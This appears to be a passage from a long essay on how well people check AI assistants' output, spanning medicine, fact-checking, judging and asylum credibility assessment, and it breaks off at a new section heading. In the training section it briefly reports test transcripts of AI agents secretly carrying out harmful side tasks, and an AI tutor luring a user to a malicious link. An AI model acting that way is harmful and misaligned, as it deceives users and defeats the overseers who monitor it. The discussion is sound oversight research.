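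Xu and colleagues then tested two kinds of help on questions where the AI was least confident. One showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their average accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. About two thirds of the improvement came on questions the AI had answered correctly, although these were well under half of the total.

| | Questions | People without help | People shown two AI answers |
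|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The increase in the second row could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time, which the researchers describe as over-reliance. That description is partly fair, because on 15 of the full set of 191 low-confidence questions, most people had been right without help and most were wrong after seeing two wrong suggestions. But across all the questions the AI got wrong, people with suggestions did no worse than people without them. The suggestions mostly failed to help people catch mistakes rather than causing new ones, which would be more alarming.

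The other kind of help was to split each question into subtasks, about nine on average. The AI answered the subtasks it was confident about, asked people the rest, and combined the results. This table shows how many questions most people got right without help, and how many were answered correctly with subtasks.

| Kind of question | Questions | Without help | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20 | 9 | 11 |
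| Long reading | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Very hard exam questions | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 43 | 36 |

Subtasks helped with search because the search questions divided into separate facts that people could look up. The gain on long reading is weak evidence about human checking, since the AI answered nearly all of those subtasks itself and the result only matched the AI's own score. Both gains were also measured on very few questions.

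The study's introduction describes the deception result as no improvement, but in the detailed results every answer was wrong, including nine that people had got right without help. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to make a user click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, none of which covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. An assistant could similarly divide the human rights lawyer's asylum claim into dates, places and documents without asking whether someone was trying to kill her. A caseworker could then check every subtask correctly and still overlook that question.

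The participants were not experts, and a pathologist or an asylum judge would know much more about their own field. GPT-5-mini is also much weaker than the best current models. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, and experts might catch a larger share of those that remained, but this study can't show whether they would.

### Why this matters for training AI

Developers use human ratings to train and evaluate AI models. If raters approve an answer that is convincing but wrong, the model can learn to produce more like it. As models take on work that raters struggle to judge, developers can give the raters an AI assistant, but then the raters also have to catch the assistant's mistakes.

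Deception is an important test of this arrangement because a developer needs to know if a model is pursuing a hidden goal. On questions about deception, GPT-5-mini's confidence predicted whether its answers were right no better than chance. In one set, AI agents did a legitimate job while some also secretly carried out a harmful task. The AI judged 58% of these transcripts correctly and people judged 42% correctly, but at least one of the two was right on 80%, so combining their judgments could have been much more accurate if there had been a way to tell which to trust on each transcript. In another set, people were better at noticing attempts to coax out personal information and the AI was better at noticing suspicious links, so assigning cases by the kind of threat might work better than assigning them by confidence.

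Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had more success with a narrower task. The Google DeepMind team asked people to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for their majority answer.

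On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest, it scored 60.5% and the majority vote of people scored 71.3%. Sending these sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then compared nine forms of help with no help on the low-confidence sentences. The only form that clearly improved average accuracy showed people the search results and selected quotations but left out the AI's reasoning and verdict.

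| | People without help | Search results and quotations |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdict right | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| AI verdict wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% |

People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right (84–86%), but clearly worse than people without help when it was wrong. Adding a confidence score, which showed when the AI was unsure, did not solve this, and neither did warnings that the information could be misleading. A "debate" format, which showed the AI's arguments for opposite verdicts, made no difference. Search results alone also made no difference, so people seem to have benefited from the AI's choice of quotations.

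When raters saw quotations, the combined accuracy of people and AI reached 91.3%. Practice may account for some of that gain, because the researchers compared these raters with an earlier group and some of them had done the task before. In a later round, the accuracy of raters working without AI assistance had risen to 82.7%, and combining their judgments with the AI's brought it to 90.3%. By then, quotations no longer made a clear difference. Showing raters the full analysis, with verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy, so experienced people may do worse with help that suits beginners.

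A 2024 meta-analysis led by Vaccaro, which Jain and colleagues cite, found that people working with AI often did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Gains were more likely where people outperformed the AI or where the AI did only part of the task. Jain and colleagues found a way to identify cases where people outperformed an AI that was better overall. Xu and colleagues later showed that this method may fail on other tasks, and that giving AI part of a task can make the result worse. Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found no advantage from combining the two, as doctors working with AI did not outperform AI alone.

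### Doctors given wrong advice

Researchers can measure d more directly by planting mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult ones with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

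| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences averaged 14 points for reasoning and 18 for the top diagnosis across all six cases. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, doctors scored about 28 points lower on reasoning in those cases, and their rate of correct top diagnoses fell by about 37 points, to just over half. That would mean they caught or avoided many of the errors, but far from all. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of doctors in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

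The trial's title attributes the result to automation bias, but the design can't fully separate that bias from the effect of losing good advice. Doctors in the comparison group had correct recommendations for every case, and no group worked without AI. Some doctors given a flawed recommendation may have failed to solve a case they could not have solved alone. To show that wrong advice does harm, a study needs to compare it with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation that made this comparison with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made a correct decision much more likely, and incorrect advice lowered accuracy below what the professionals achieved unaided.

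Experience helps people catch an assistant's mistakes, but even experienced people miss many. Sánchez describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the rate fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

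In studies that plant errors, researchers make the errors frequent enough to count and choose ones that matter. In a hospital, an AI system might be wrong far less often, and doctors could order another test or talk to the patient. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign that doctors were copying the AI's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the assessments from the notes of those who had not. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but doctors who write in their own words can still overlook a serious mistake.

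### Seeing the AI's opinion before or after

Doctors who write down a diagnosis before they see the AI's have something to compare it with. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this with 70 American doctors and up to six written cases each. One group saw a GPT-4 system's opinion before giving their own. The other group gave their own answers first, then entered them into the system and could revise them. The system also listed points of agreement and disagreement and criticised both sets of diagnoses.

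| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion second | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors did clearly better with the AI than without it, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. The overall difference between the two orders could be chance, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. This is evidence against having doctors commit to a view first, at least when the AI is good. The AI's advice contained no planted errors, and the AI alone scored higher than unaided doctors, so following its advice usually helped.

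The scores without AI came from the doctors who assessed each case before seeing the AI's opinion, so some of their improvement may have come from taking another look at the case. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, or 8% of the total. The scores do not show how serious those 12 changes were, which a hospital would want to know.

Doctors who answered first also influenced the AI. In a sample of cases, when the AI had seen the doctor's three diagnoses, its own list contained all of them 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not. This happened even though its instructions were to analyse the case independently. A doctor could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should have the AI answer before it sees the doctor's diagnoses.

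Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which both doctors and laypeople deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. The two sets of results are compatible because deference improves the score when the AI is right and lowers it when the AI is wrong. Whether people should see the AI's recommendation first therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm its errors do.

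### What happens to people's skills

The value of d can also change over time. If doctors who work with AI gradually lose the ability to find tumours without it, they will also become worse at noticing the tumours it misses.

In August 2025, the *Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* published a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of several Polish centres that had begun using AI to mark possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The study compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A commentary quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025) called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

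The study was observational, so the patients examined afterwards may have differed from the earlier ones, and other things at the centres may have changed. Doctors might also have kept their skills but become less attentive when the AI was switched off. The result for the patient is the same, but inattention would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The Norwegian study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. This table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

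| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group performed clearly better or worse after using AI than before.

The two studies conflict only mildly. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 27%. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the plausible range for the change in odds runs from 24% lower to 12% higher, which just excludes a fall as large as Poland's but not a smaller one. The studies also counted different kinds of growth. Three of the seven less experienced Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and those who were still learning may have improved with practice, which would have hidden some loss of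 skill.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) is also reassuring. In this small, retrospective comparison of six doctors, those who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. The evidence so far does not settle whether AI erodes doctors' skills. It also concerns a tool that draws attention to something on a screen, whereas an assistant that writes the whole diagnosis leaves the doctor less to practise.

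### Ignoring advice is different from catching errors

Judges in the United States have used algorithmic advice for years, mostly scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and concluded that these scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time. Their error rates in predicting who would reoffend were not detectably different from those of judges without the scores. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence declined over time.

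Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely too heavily on these tools, and think this should ease fears of automation bias. But judges who often disagree with a tool aren't necessarily catching its errors. Suppose two judges each receive 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and each overrides 30. If Judge A overrides at random, he will catch about 6 of the errors on average, while Judge B, who is good at recognising bad advice, will catch more.

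| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 6 | 18 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 24 | 12 |
| Correct decisions | 62 | 86 |

A judge who always followed the advice would make 80 correct decisions. Judge A makes fewer and Judge B makes more, but a court that recorded only how often they overrode the advice could not tell them apart. In yes-or-no decisions, overriding the advice improves accuracy only if more than half of the overridden recommendations are wrong.

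Real judges seem to include both types. The review describes a study of 62 judges in which a minority did better than the algorithm when they departed from it. These judges were less likely to release defendants who were charged with violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although having such an address barely predicts misconduct.

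An override can also be reasonable when the forecast is right. A judge may accept that someone is unlikely to reoffend and still impose a prison sentence because the crime was serious. That makes error rates hard to interpret in sentencing.

The results may not apply to language models. A risk score is a number based on a few facts, such as age and criminal record, while a language model can produce a fluent argument that mentions the details of the case. The trial of JudgeGPT in Pakistan measured output and writing quality, not how many of the assistant's mistakes judges caught. Experts can also distrust AI too much. Medical Economics reports that about three quarters of studies on the subject find people overriding algorithmic advice even after learning it is more accurate, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts.

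### Ways to improve the check

Deciding first is most useful where the AI's errors are dangerous and the person has a good chance of knowing better. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who followed the instructions to answer first took about a minute and a half longer per case. Deciding first can also make people stubborn. Xu and colleagues noticed that some participants who had formed a strong opinion from a long text rejected a correct AI suggestion. A caseworker could limit both problems by noting the main facts after reading the transcript and waiting to reach a conclusion until after reading the summary.

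So far, planted errors have been more useful for measuring how well people check an assistant's work than for teaching them to check it better. None of these trials tested whether people who expect planted errors become better at finding real ones. This is plausible, because users get little practice disagreeing with an assistant that is nearly always right. People in the Pakistan trial still missed errors after a 20-hour course, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether the course helped.

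Planting errors would let an office estimate d, even if it taught nobody anything. The Home Office could insert known omissions into some summaries, count how many caseworkers notice, and correct any they miss before anyone decides the claims. If caseworkers caught half of 100 planted omissions, d would probably lie between 40% and 60%. The planted omissions would need to resemble the tool's real ones, since caseworkers might otherwise become good at spotting only the planted kind.

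There is better evidence for linking to sources, provided the reader sees the evidence before the AI's conclusion or without it. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, quotations helped, but adding reasoning and a verdict led people to accept wrong answers. Research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise finds that people defer to AI more when its output is hard to verify, and that explanations do not reliably prevent this. But the raters in Jain's experiments were checking whether a sentence was true and were not asked what it left out, so the result does not show that quotations would help a caseworker notice the missing brakes.

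A second reviewer can catch what the first one misses if the two work separately. In the same experiments, taking the majority answer of about five people raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. If five people were each right 75% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. The actual gain was much smaller because people tend to find the same sentences difficult.

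Showing every reviewer the same AI answer may shrink the gain further. On the low-confidence questions in the study by Xu and colleagues, majority voting raised accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2% among people without help, but only from 38.3% to 38.5% among people who had seen the AI's two suggestions. With only 122 questions, the difference could be partly chance, but it fits what we would expect if the suggestions led people to make the same mistakes. A hospital that pays for a second doctor should therefore ask that doctor to record a diagnosis before seeing either the AI's answer or the first doctor's.

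## Whether credibility and the weight of evidence should be judged by people

Quebec's chief judges keep AI out of credibility assessments, and auditing standards require the external auditor to make significant evaluations. These rules may rest on a belief that people judge such matters more accurately. If so, better software could make the rules obsolete. The rules may also rest on a duty that officials owe the people they judge, which a test of accuracy would not measure.

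### How well people and AI detect lies

In a typical lie-detection experiment, volunteers watch or read statements, about half of them false, and say which are lies. Guessing would score 50%. A 2006 meta-analysis by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo put average accuracy at about 54%. Police officers and other professionals did not do significantly better, according to the research summary in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025). People tend to assume honesty, so they recognise true statements more often than false ones. They can reach about 70% with structured methods, such as scoring a transcript for its amount of detail.

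Software built for the purpose does somewhat better. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 years of programs that classify text as true or deceptive and estimated their average accuracy at 74.4%. Programs based on large language models did no better than simpler ones. That figure may be too high, because researchers tested only about a quarter of the programs on data from a separate source, and those programs tended to score lower. Only 12% of the research reports used statements whose truth someone could fully verify. Fake reviews were the most common subject, and a program that can detect a fake hotel review may be useless for assessing an account of a police raid.

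General-purpose language models have done worse. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested four of them, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 700 statements from hotel reviews, court trials, interviews about cheating and descriptions of friends. The models were right 54.6% of the time, about the same as people. Stronger models may do better, though in the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's confidence also did not indicate when it was right about deception.

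Markowitz and Levine also instructed the models to apply seven theories of how liars behave. Accuracy changed little, ranging from 51% to 59%, but the share of statements the models classified as truthful ranged from 32% to 88%. An asylum office that rewrote its instructions could therefore cause a tool to classify far fewer statements as truthful without making it noticeably better at distinguishing lies from truth.

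An error rate that sounds tolerable can also do a lot of harm when most people are honest. Suppose 800 of 1,000 asylum applicants are telling the truth and 200 are lying about something important. The table compares two assessors, one as accurate as the average person in the experiments and one as accurate as the average program. For simplicity, each is assumed to be as good at recognising truths as lies.

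| | Right 54% of the time | Right 74% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful applicants disbelieved | 368 | 208 |
| Lying applicants disbelieved | 108 | 148 |
| Share of disbelieved applicants who told the truth | 77% | 58% |

Even the more accurate assessor would be wrong about most of the applicants it disbelieved, so neither assessor should decide a claim based on how a statement sounds.

### Checking a story against evidence

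Few officials have to work as the volunteers did. Markowitz and Levine point out that the two best ways to detect a lie are evidence and confessions, and their test allowed neither. A caseworker can compare the human rights lawyer's account with her indictment, the threatening letter and reports on military trials in country B. AI is much better suited to this than to reading her face or her choice of words. Software can compare every date in a long interview with every date in the file, and a person can check each mismatch.

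This only works when there is something to compare. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) observes that training a model on more legal texts will not help it determine whether a particular person was in a particular place at a particular time. When the evidence doesn't settle a question, rules on the burden of proof determine who loses. An AI system that simply chose the more likely account could bypass those rules.

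Asylum claims lack evidence more often than most other cases do. Criminal courts usually have other witnesses and may have forensic tests, while most refugee decisions depend on whether the official believes the applicant, according to *Psychological research evidence in refugee status determination*. In *Adjudicating Credibility*, a survey of American legal professionals, 68% of the 75 who answered said that findings against a client's credibility had contributed to refusals at least sometimes.

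### What asylum officials rely on

Immigration judges in the UK told an independent commission that they relied on "common sense and experience" to decide whom to believe. *Untested assumptions* (Herlihy and Turner, 2015) gives examples from an earlier study, in which Herlihy, Turner and a colleague read British judgments and identified the judges' assumptions about how truthful people behave. One judge doubted a man's account because he had sent his wife to safety before his sister, who had been raped. Others assumed that a rape survivor would tell an official about the rape at the first interview, although shame and the symptoms of trauma make this difficult.

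Many officials also look for contradictions. In a Swedish study, this was the most common rule of thumb among migration officials. Herlihy and Turner tested this rule with 39 refugees who had come to Britain through a resettlement programme and had no reason to lie. The researchers interviewed them twice about the same events, and every refugee changed some answers. Details at the edge of a traumatic event changed more than the central facts. Refugees with more severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and a longer gap between interviews contradicted themselves more, so an official who applied this rule would be most likely to disbelieve the most traumatised people.

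Research on other witnesses has found similar results. *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?* reports that the consistency of a witness's account is not strongly related to its accuracy. Someone who honestly corrects a mistake may even look like a liar, as *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* notes about innocent suspects who first give a wrong alibi.

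Officials elsewhere make similar mistakes. Baade and Gölz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Credibility Assessment in German Asylum Cases*, analysed 236 court decisions and found that judges used accepted criteria such as consistency and detail, but also relied on applicants' conduct, which research has thoroughly discredited as a guide to honesty. *Psychological assumptions underlying credibility assessments in Finnish asylum determinations* examined 56 cases and found assumptions that conflict with psychological research. The sample consisted mostly of failed claims because Finnish officials do not have to explain in writing why they believed a successful applicant, so it provides less evidence of how officials reach a favourable view.

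Given this record, human credibility judgments are hard to defend on grounds of accuracy. But an AI system could easily inherit the same faults. Nobody has a large collection of asylum interviews labelled as true or false, so a developer would probably have to train the system on past decisions. The system would then learn to predict whom officials would disbelieve, and its test score would measure how closely it matched their decisions.

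### What credibility means in other fields

A review led by Jarlner found that even within refugee law, some researchers treat credibility as a feature of the testimony, while others treat it as a quality of the person. A caseworker could reasonably doubt one date in the lawyer's account without thinking her dishonest, but an official who sees credibility as a personal trait may then doubt everything else she says.

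In court, a witness's credibility depends on honesty, memory and whether the witness could see what happened. Lawyers can test all three in cross-examination, and another witness can contradict the account.

An auditor who asks a finance director why revenue jumped in December has to consider whether the answer is honest, but can usually check it against documents instead of judging the director's manner. If the director says a large customer ordered early, there should be an order, a delivery note and a payment. AI can find and match these documents, so an audit firm can delegate much of the checking. The auditor should still notice if the director keeps changing the explanation, since that may be a reason to look for fraud elsewhere in the accounts.

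A doctor usually wants to know whether a patient's history is reliable enough to guide treatment, since it may be wrong if the patient is confused, ashamed or ill. *Assessing asylum seekers, refugees and undocumented migrants* advises clinicians that trauma can muddle a patient's timeline, and suggests going over the inconsistent parts with the patient. The clinician treats a contradiction as a reason to ask another question, whereas an asylum official might cite it in a refusal. The article also says that one patient's poor memory may have affected his asylum claim.

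Intelligence agencies grade the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of its information. A widely used system gives each report a letter from A to F for the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the information. A report graded B5 contains improbable information from a usually reliable source. An assistant could help with both grades by retrieving the source's past reports and searching for independent confirmation. It would have more trouble judging whether the source had recently gained a reason to lie, which the officer who meets that person might notice.

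Such grades are useful only if analysts apply them consistently. An agency can test this by asking several analysts to grade the same reports separately, then giving them some of the reports again months later. The most informative reports would be those like B5, where the source is usually reliable but the information seems improbable, because an analyst may let the source's reputation decide both grades. The agency could test an AI model the same way. Even if the model were more consistent than the analysts, its grades could still be wrong, because it could overrate the same kind of source every time.

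### AI as an appeal judge

Besides assessing credibility, judges decide how much weight to give a precedent or an argument. Researchers have compared people with AI more directly on this task than on assessing credibility.

In an experiment by the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, 31 US federal judges heard a simulated appeal against a war crimes conviction. The defendant had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the judges had to decide whether he could be guilty without having specifically directed his help towards the crimes. About half received a precedent that supported the conviction, and the rest received one that supported reversing it. The researchers also varied whether the defendant had shown remorse and worked for reconciliation or had mocked the tribunal, which should not have affected the judges' decision.

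In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times, 25 for each combination of precedent and defendant, and compared its answers with those of 91 law students from an earlier experiment. Their figures imply that each group upheld convictions at about these rates.

| | GPT-4o | Judges | Law students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supported conviction | 98% | 65% | 92% |
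| Precedent supported reversal | 76% | 86% | 60% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 90% | 56% | 77% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 84% | 93% | 77% |

The judges were much harder on the unsympathetic defendant, while GPT-4o and the students made little or no distinction. Precedent shifted GPT-4o's decisions in the right direction, but not the judges'. GPT-4o still upheld about three quarters of convictions when the precedent favoured reversal, and Posner and Saran suspect it leaned towards upholding whatever the lower court had decided. The students followed precedent more closely than GPT-4o did.

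The comparison has other limits. The precedents were persuasive rather than binding, so a judge who departed from one had not necessarily made a legal error. Thirty-one judges is a small sample, and GPT-4o worked from summaries of the longest documents. Posner and Saran reran the case on newer models, several of which could read all the documents in full. Most still decided more like students than like judges, but a few responded to the defendant's character. GPT-4o had the details of that character in the briefs and agreed facts, which it received in full, so Posner and Saran's suggestion that the summaries may have removed them is unlikely to explain the difference.

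A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), found a larger gap. It used an experiment in which 61 federal judges chose which state's law applied to a car accident. Kansas law capped part of the injured passenger's damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law allowed the full $750,000. Some judges had to apply a fixed rule, that the law of the place of the accident governs. Others had to apply a looser standard, which pointed to the state where both people lived. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time, slightly above chance.

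In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran do not conclude that AI should replace judges. They argue that if following precedent and ignoring sympathy made GPT-4o the better judge, law students would be better judges than experienced professionals, which few people believe. They also take seriously the legal realist view that good judges sometimes depart from the formal law to avoid an unjust or absurd result. On that view, a high score for following the law could be a defect. Because there is no agreed measure of a good judgment to settle the matter, they suggest that AI might decide low-stakes disputes that only require applying rules mechanically, with human judges able to review the results.

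The comparison with students is less convincing than it first appears, because students could be better than judges at applying a precedent to agreed facts and still be much worse at running a trial or noticing that a witness is frightened. The judges' departures from the law also don't look much like wisdom. In the war crimes case, they upheld more convictions when the precedent favoured reversal. In the accident case, their choices did not follow sympathy for either party, and Posner and Saran describe the pattern as rather random. If the judges were setting the rules aside to do justice, researchers should be able to detect what they were aiming for, though a short exercise about invented people may not show judges at their best.

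Neither experiment tested whether AI can judge credibility. In the war crimes case the facts were agreed, and in the accident case another judge had already found the facts. The results are therefore evidence that AI can apply law to settled facts, a task Quebec's guidelines also reserve for judges, but they give no reason to let AI decide whom to believe.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

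Even if an AI system became better than officials at judging asylum applicants' honesty, many people would still object to letting it decide whether the lawyer from country B was telling the truth.

One reason is that she is entitled to be heard by someone who can understand her. She is describing a beating and her cousin's murder, and a human listener can grasp what those events meant to her in a way that a machine may not. Being heard also matters to people whose claims are refused. She might accept a refusal more readily from someone who had plainly tried to understand her account.

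The best reply is that human officials often fail to understand the applicant. The caseworker who decides her claim may never have met her. An official who is tired at the end of a long day, or who thinks a real victim would have remembered the month of the second raid, has not understood her either, and she may be deported as a result. Lawyers can also manufacture understanding. Eastwood (2026), who studied American asylum lawyers, describes how they turn applicants into coherent protagonists so that the judge feels an affinity with them. An equally truthful applicant without a skilled lawyer may get less sympathy. If being heard is what matters, the office should make sure whoever decides the claim meets the applicant, and it could still use AI to check the file.

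Another reason is the moral burden of disbelieving someone. Rejecting the lawyer's account in effect tells her that she invented her own torture. A person who has to say this may hesitate and look at the evidence again. Some experimental evidence suggests that AI can weaken that hesitation. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues cite a study in which people were less willing to accuse others of lying without an algorithm to support them. Those who chose to see the algorithm's prediction were more likely to go along with an accusation than those who were shown it automatically.

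But hesitation does not necessarily improve judgment. In their own experiment, Loconte and colleagues showed 373 people statements about events such as car accidents, together with verdicts from an invented AI system. Participants rejected the most confident verdicts more often than the uncertain ones, especially when the verdict was that someone was lying. Participants' involvement either worsened the results or made no difference, even when the system was right 89% of the time. The researchers attribute this partly to people's overconfidence in their ability to spot lies, and suggest that reluctance to accuse may also have contributed.

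Whether that reluctance is desirable depends on whom a mistake would harm. In an asylum claim, it protects the applicant, who could be killed after a wrongful refusal. In a criminal trial, a judge who is reluctant to call a prosecution witness a liar may convict an innocent person. An official who refuses claims every week may also stop feeling this reluctance. Officials are most likely to keep feeling it if they have to put the doubts to the applicant in person, whether or not software found them.

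The third reason is discretion. Rules cannot anticipate every case, so a person should be able to depart from one when following it would be cruel or absurd. COMPAS's *Possible, probable, plausible* argues that removing officials' discretion over facts would be unwise in asylum claims, where true accounts of persecution are often strange. A rule that treats an unlikely escape as a lie would penalize applicants who really did escape that way.

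However, discretion can be harsh as well as merciful. Posner and Saran discuss a study of bail in New York, where the law allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. A statistical model of that risk could have reduced jailing by 41.9% without any increase in crime, partly because many judges also considered the seriousness of the charge, which the law excluded. Defendants spent time in jail because of this, though some people would call it sensible resistance to a bad law. An office could keep discretion but make it less arbitrary if AI stated what the rule required and the official then had to justify any departure. COMPAS likewise aims to make decisions clearer and more consistent without removing the official's discretion.

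Posner most strongly prefers a human judge where the law gives no clear answer. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), he said that if a case comes down to a coin toss, a person should do the tossing, so that others can dispute the result. This is reasonable for close calls, where replacing the human judge with AI would improve accuracy little. It is harder to defend if a test shows that people make many more serious mistakes than the AI, because those wrongly deported or jailed suffer for everyone else's preference. Nobody can yet run such a test for asylum decisions, so the case for leaving any decision to disbelieve an applicant to a person remains strong.

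### What a list of inconsistencies does

An assistant can still do much of the work around a credibility judgment. It can find the passages about each event, line up the dates, compare them with the documents and draft neutral questions for the applicant. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026), which used language models to classify Canadian refugee decisions, describes the models as reliable at extracting information from legal texts if people check the results.

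Even an accurate list of inconsistencies can mislead, although listing them looks like the safest of these tasks because the caseworker can check every item against the transcript. Suppose the lawyer's two interviews contain 12 small discrepancies. An unaided caseworker might notice three and consider them unimportant. Software would list all 12 on one page, which would make the same account look much less credible. Officials would need to adjust their expectations, because they learned how many contradictions are normal from their own incomplete reading.

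The number of discrepancies matters less than how much more common they are among liars. The odds that someone is lying change according to this formula:

odds after the finding = odds before × (share of liars with the finding ÷ share of truthful people with it)

In the earlier example, 20% of the 1,000 applicants are lying, so the odds that an applicant is lying are 200 to 800, or 0.25, before any contradiction is considered. Suppose that 95% of liars and 90% of truthful applicants contradict themselves on some minor detail. The ratio of these rates is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so a minor contradiction raises the chance that an applicant is lying only from 20% to 21%. Now suppose that 10% of liars but only 2% of truthful applicants change their account of who arrested them. The ratio is 5, so such a change raises the chance from 20% to 56%.

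The percentages are invented. In a 2015 review of the research, Herlihy and Turner said the next big challenge was to find out whether truthful and deceptive accounts differ in their patterns of discrepancy. Without figures on this, an assistant can point out that two passages conflict but has no sound basis for scoring how much the conflict should count. If it ranks the contradictions by importance or colours some of them red, it has begun to judge credibility. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that interface design affects how judges use a language model's output, and a list of contradictions is an example.

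When human experts take on part of an assessment, their findings already seem to influence the decision. *Expert medico-legal reports* examined 97 Dutch reports in which specialists judged how well asylum seekers' symptoms fitted their stories. The specialists' findings on physical signs of torture predicted which claims succeeded. The reports may not have changed the outcomes, since officials might have believed the same applicants anyway, but an office should still expect a credibility finding from an AI assistant to influence the decision.

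A fairer list would include the points on which the lawyer's account stayed the same, such as the three raids, the arrest and the beating. It would quote the conflicting passages side by side and mention anything that might explain the differences, such as a change of interpreter or a gap of several months. It would not count or score the discrepancies. The caseworker would then discuss them with the lawyer before deciding whether any of them mattered.

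AI could also examine the caseworker's reasoning. *Managing Fuzziness* reports that language models can identify the credibility factors that Danish asylum decisions rely on. A similar tool could read a draft refusal and point out that it depends on the applicant's demeanour, or on a minor date that changed between interviews. The caseworker would still decide whether to believe the lawyer, but would have to reconsider a bad reason before sending it to her.

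## Whether a human's final decision keeps anyone accountable

If a tribunal overturns the refusal of the human rights lawyer's asylum claim, the refusal letter will show which caseworker signed it. Bovens's definition of accountability also requires that the caseworker can explain the decision, that someone can question it, and that consequences can follow. Those consequences will do little to prevent similar mistakes unless they affect a person or organisation that could have prevented this one.

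Ministers and department heads have long signed work that other people prepared, so courts had to decide what a signature requires well before officials used AI.

### Older rules for human helpers

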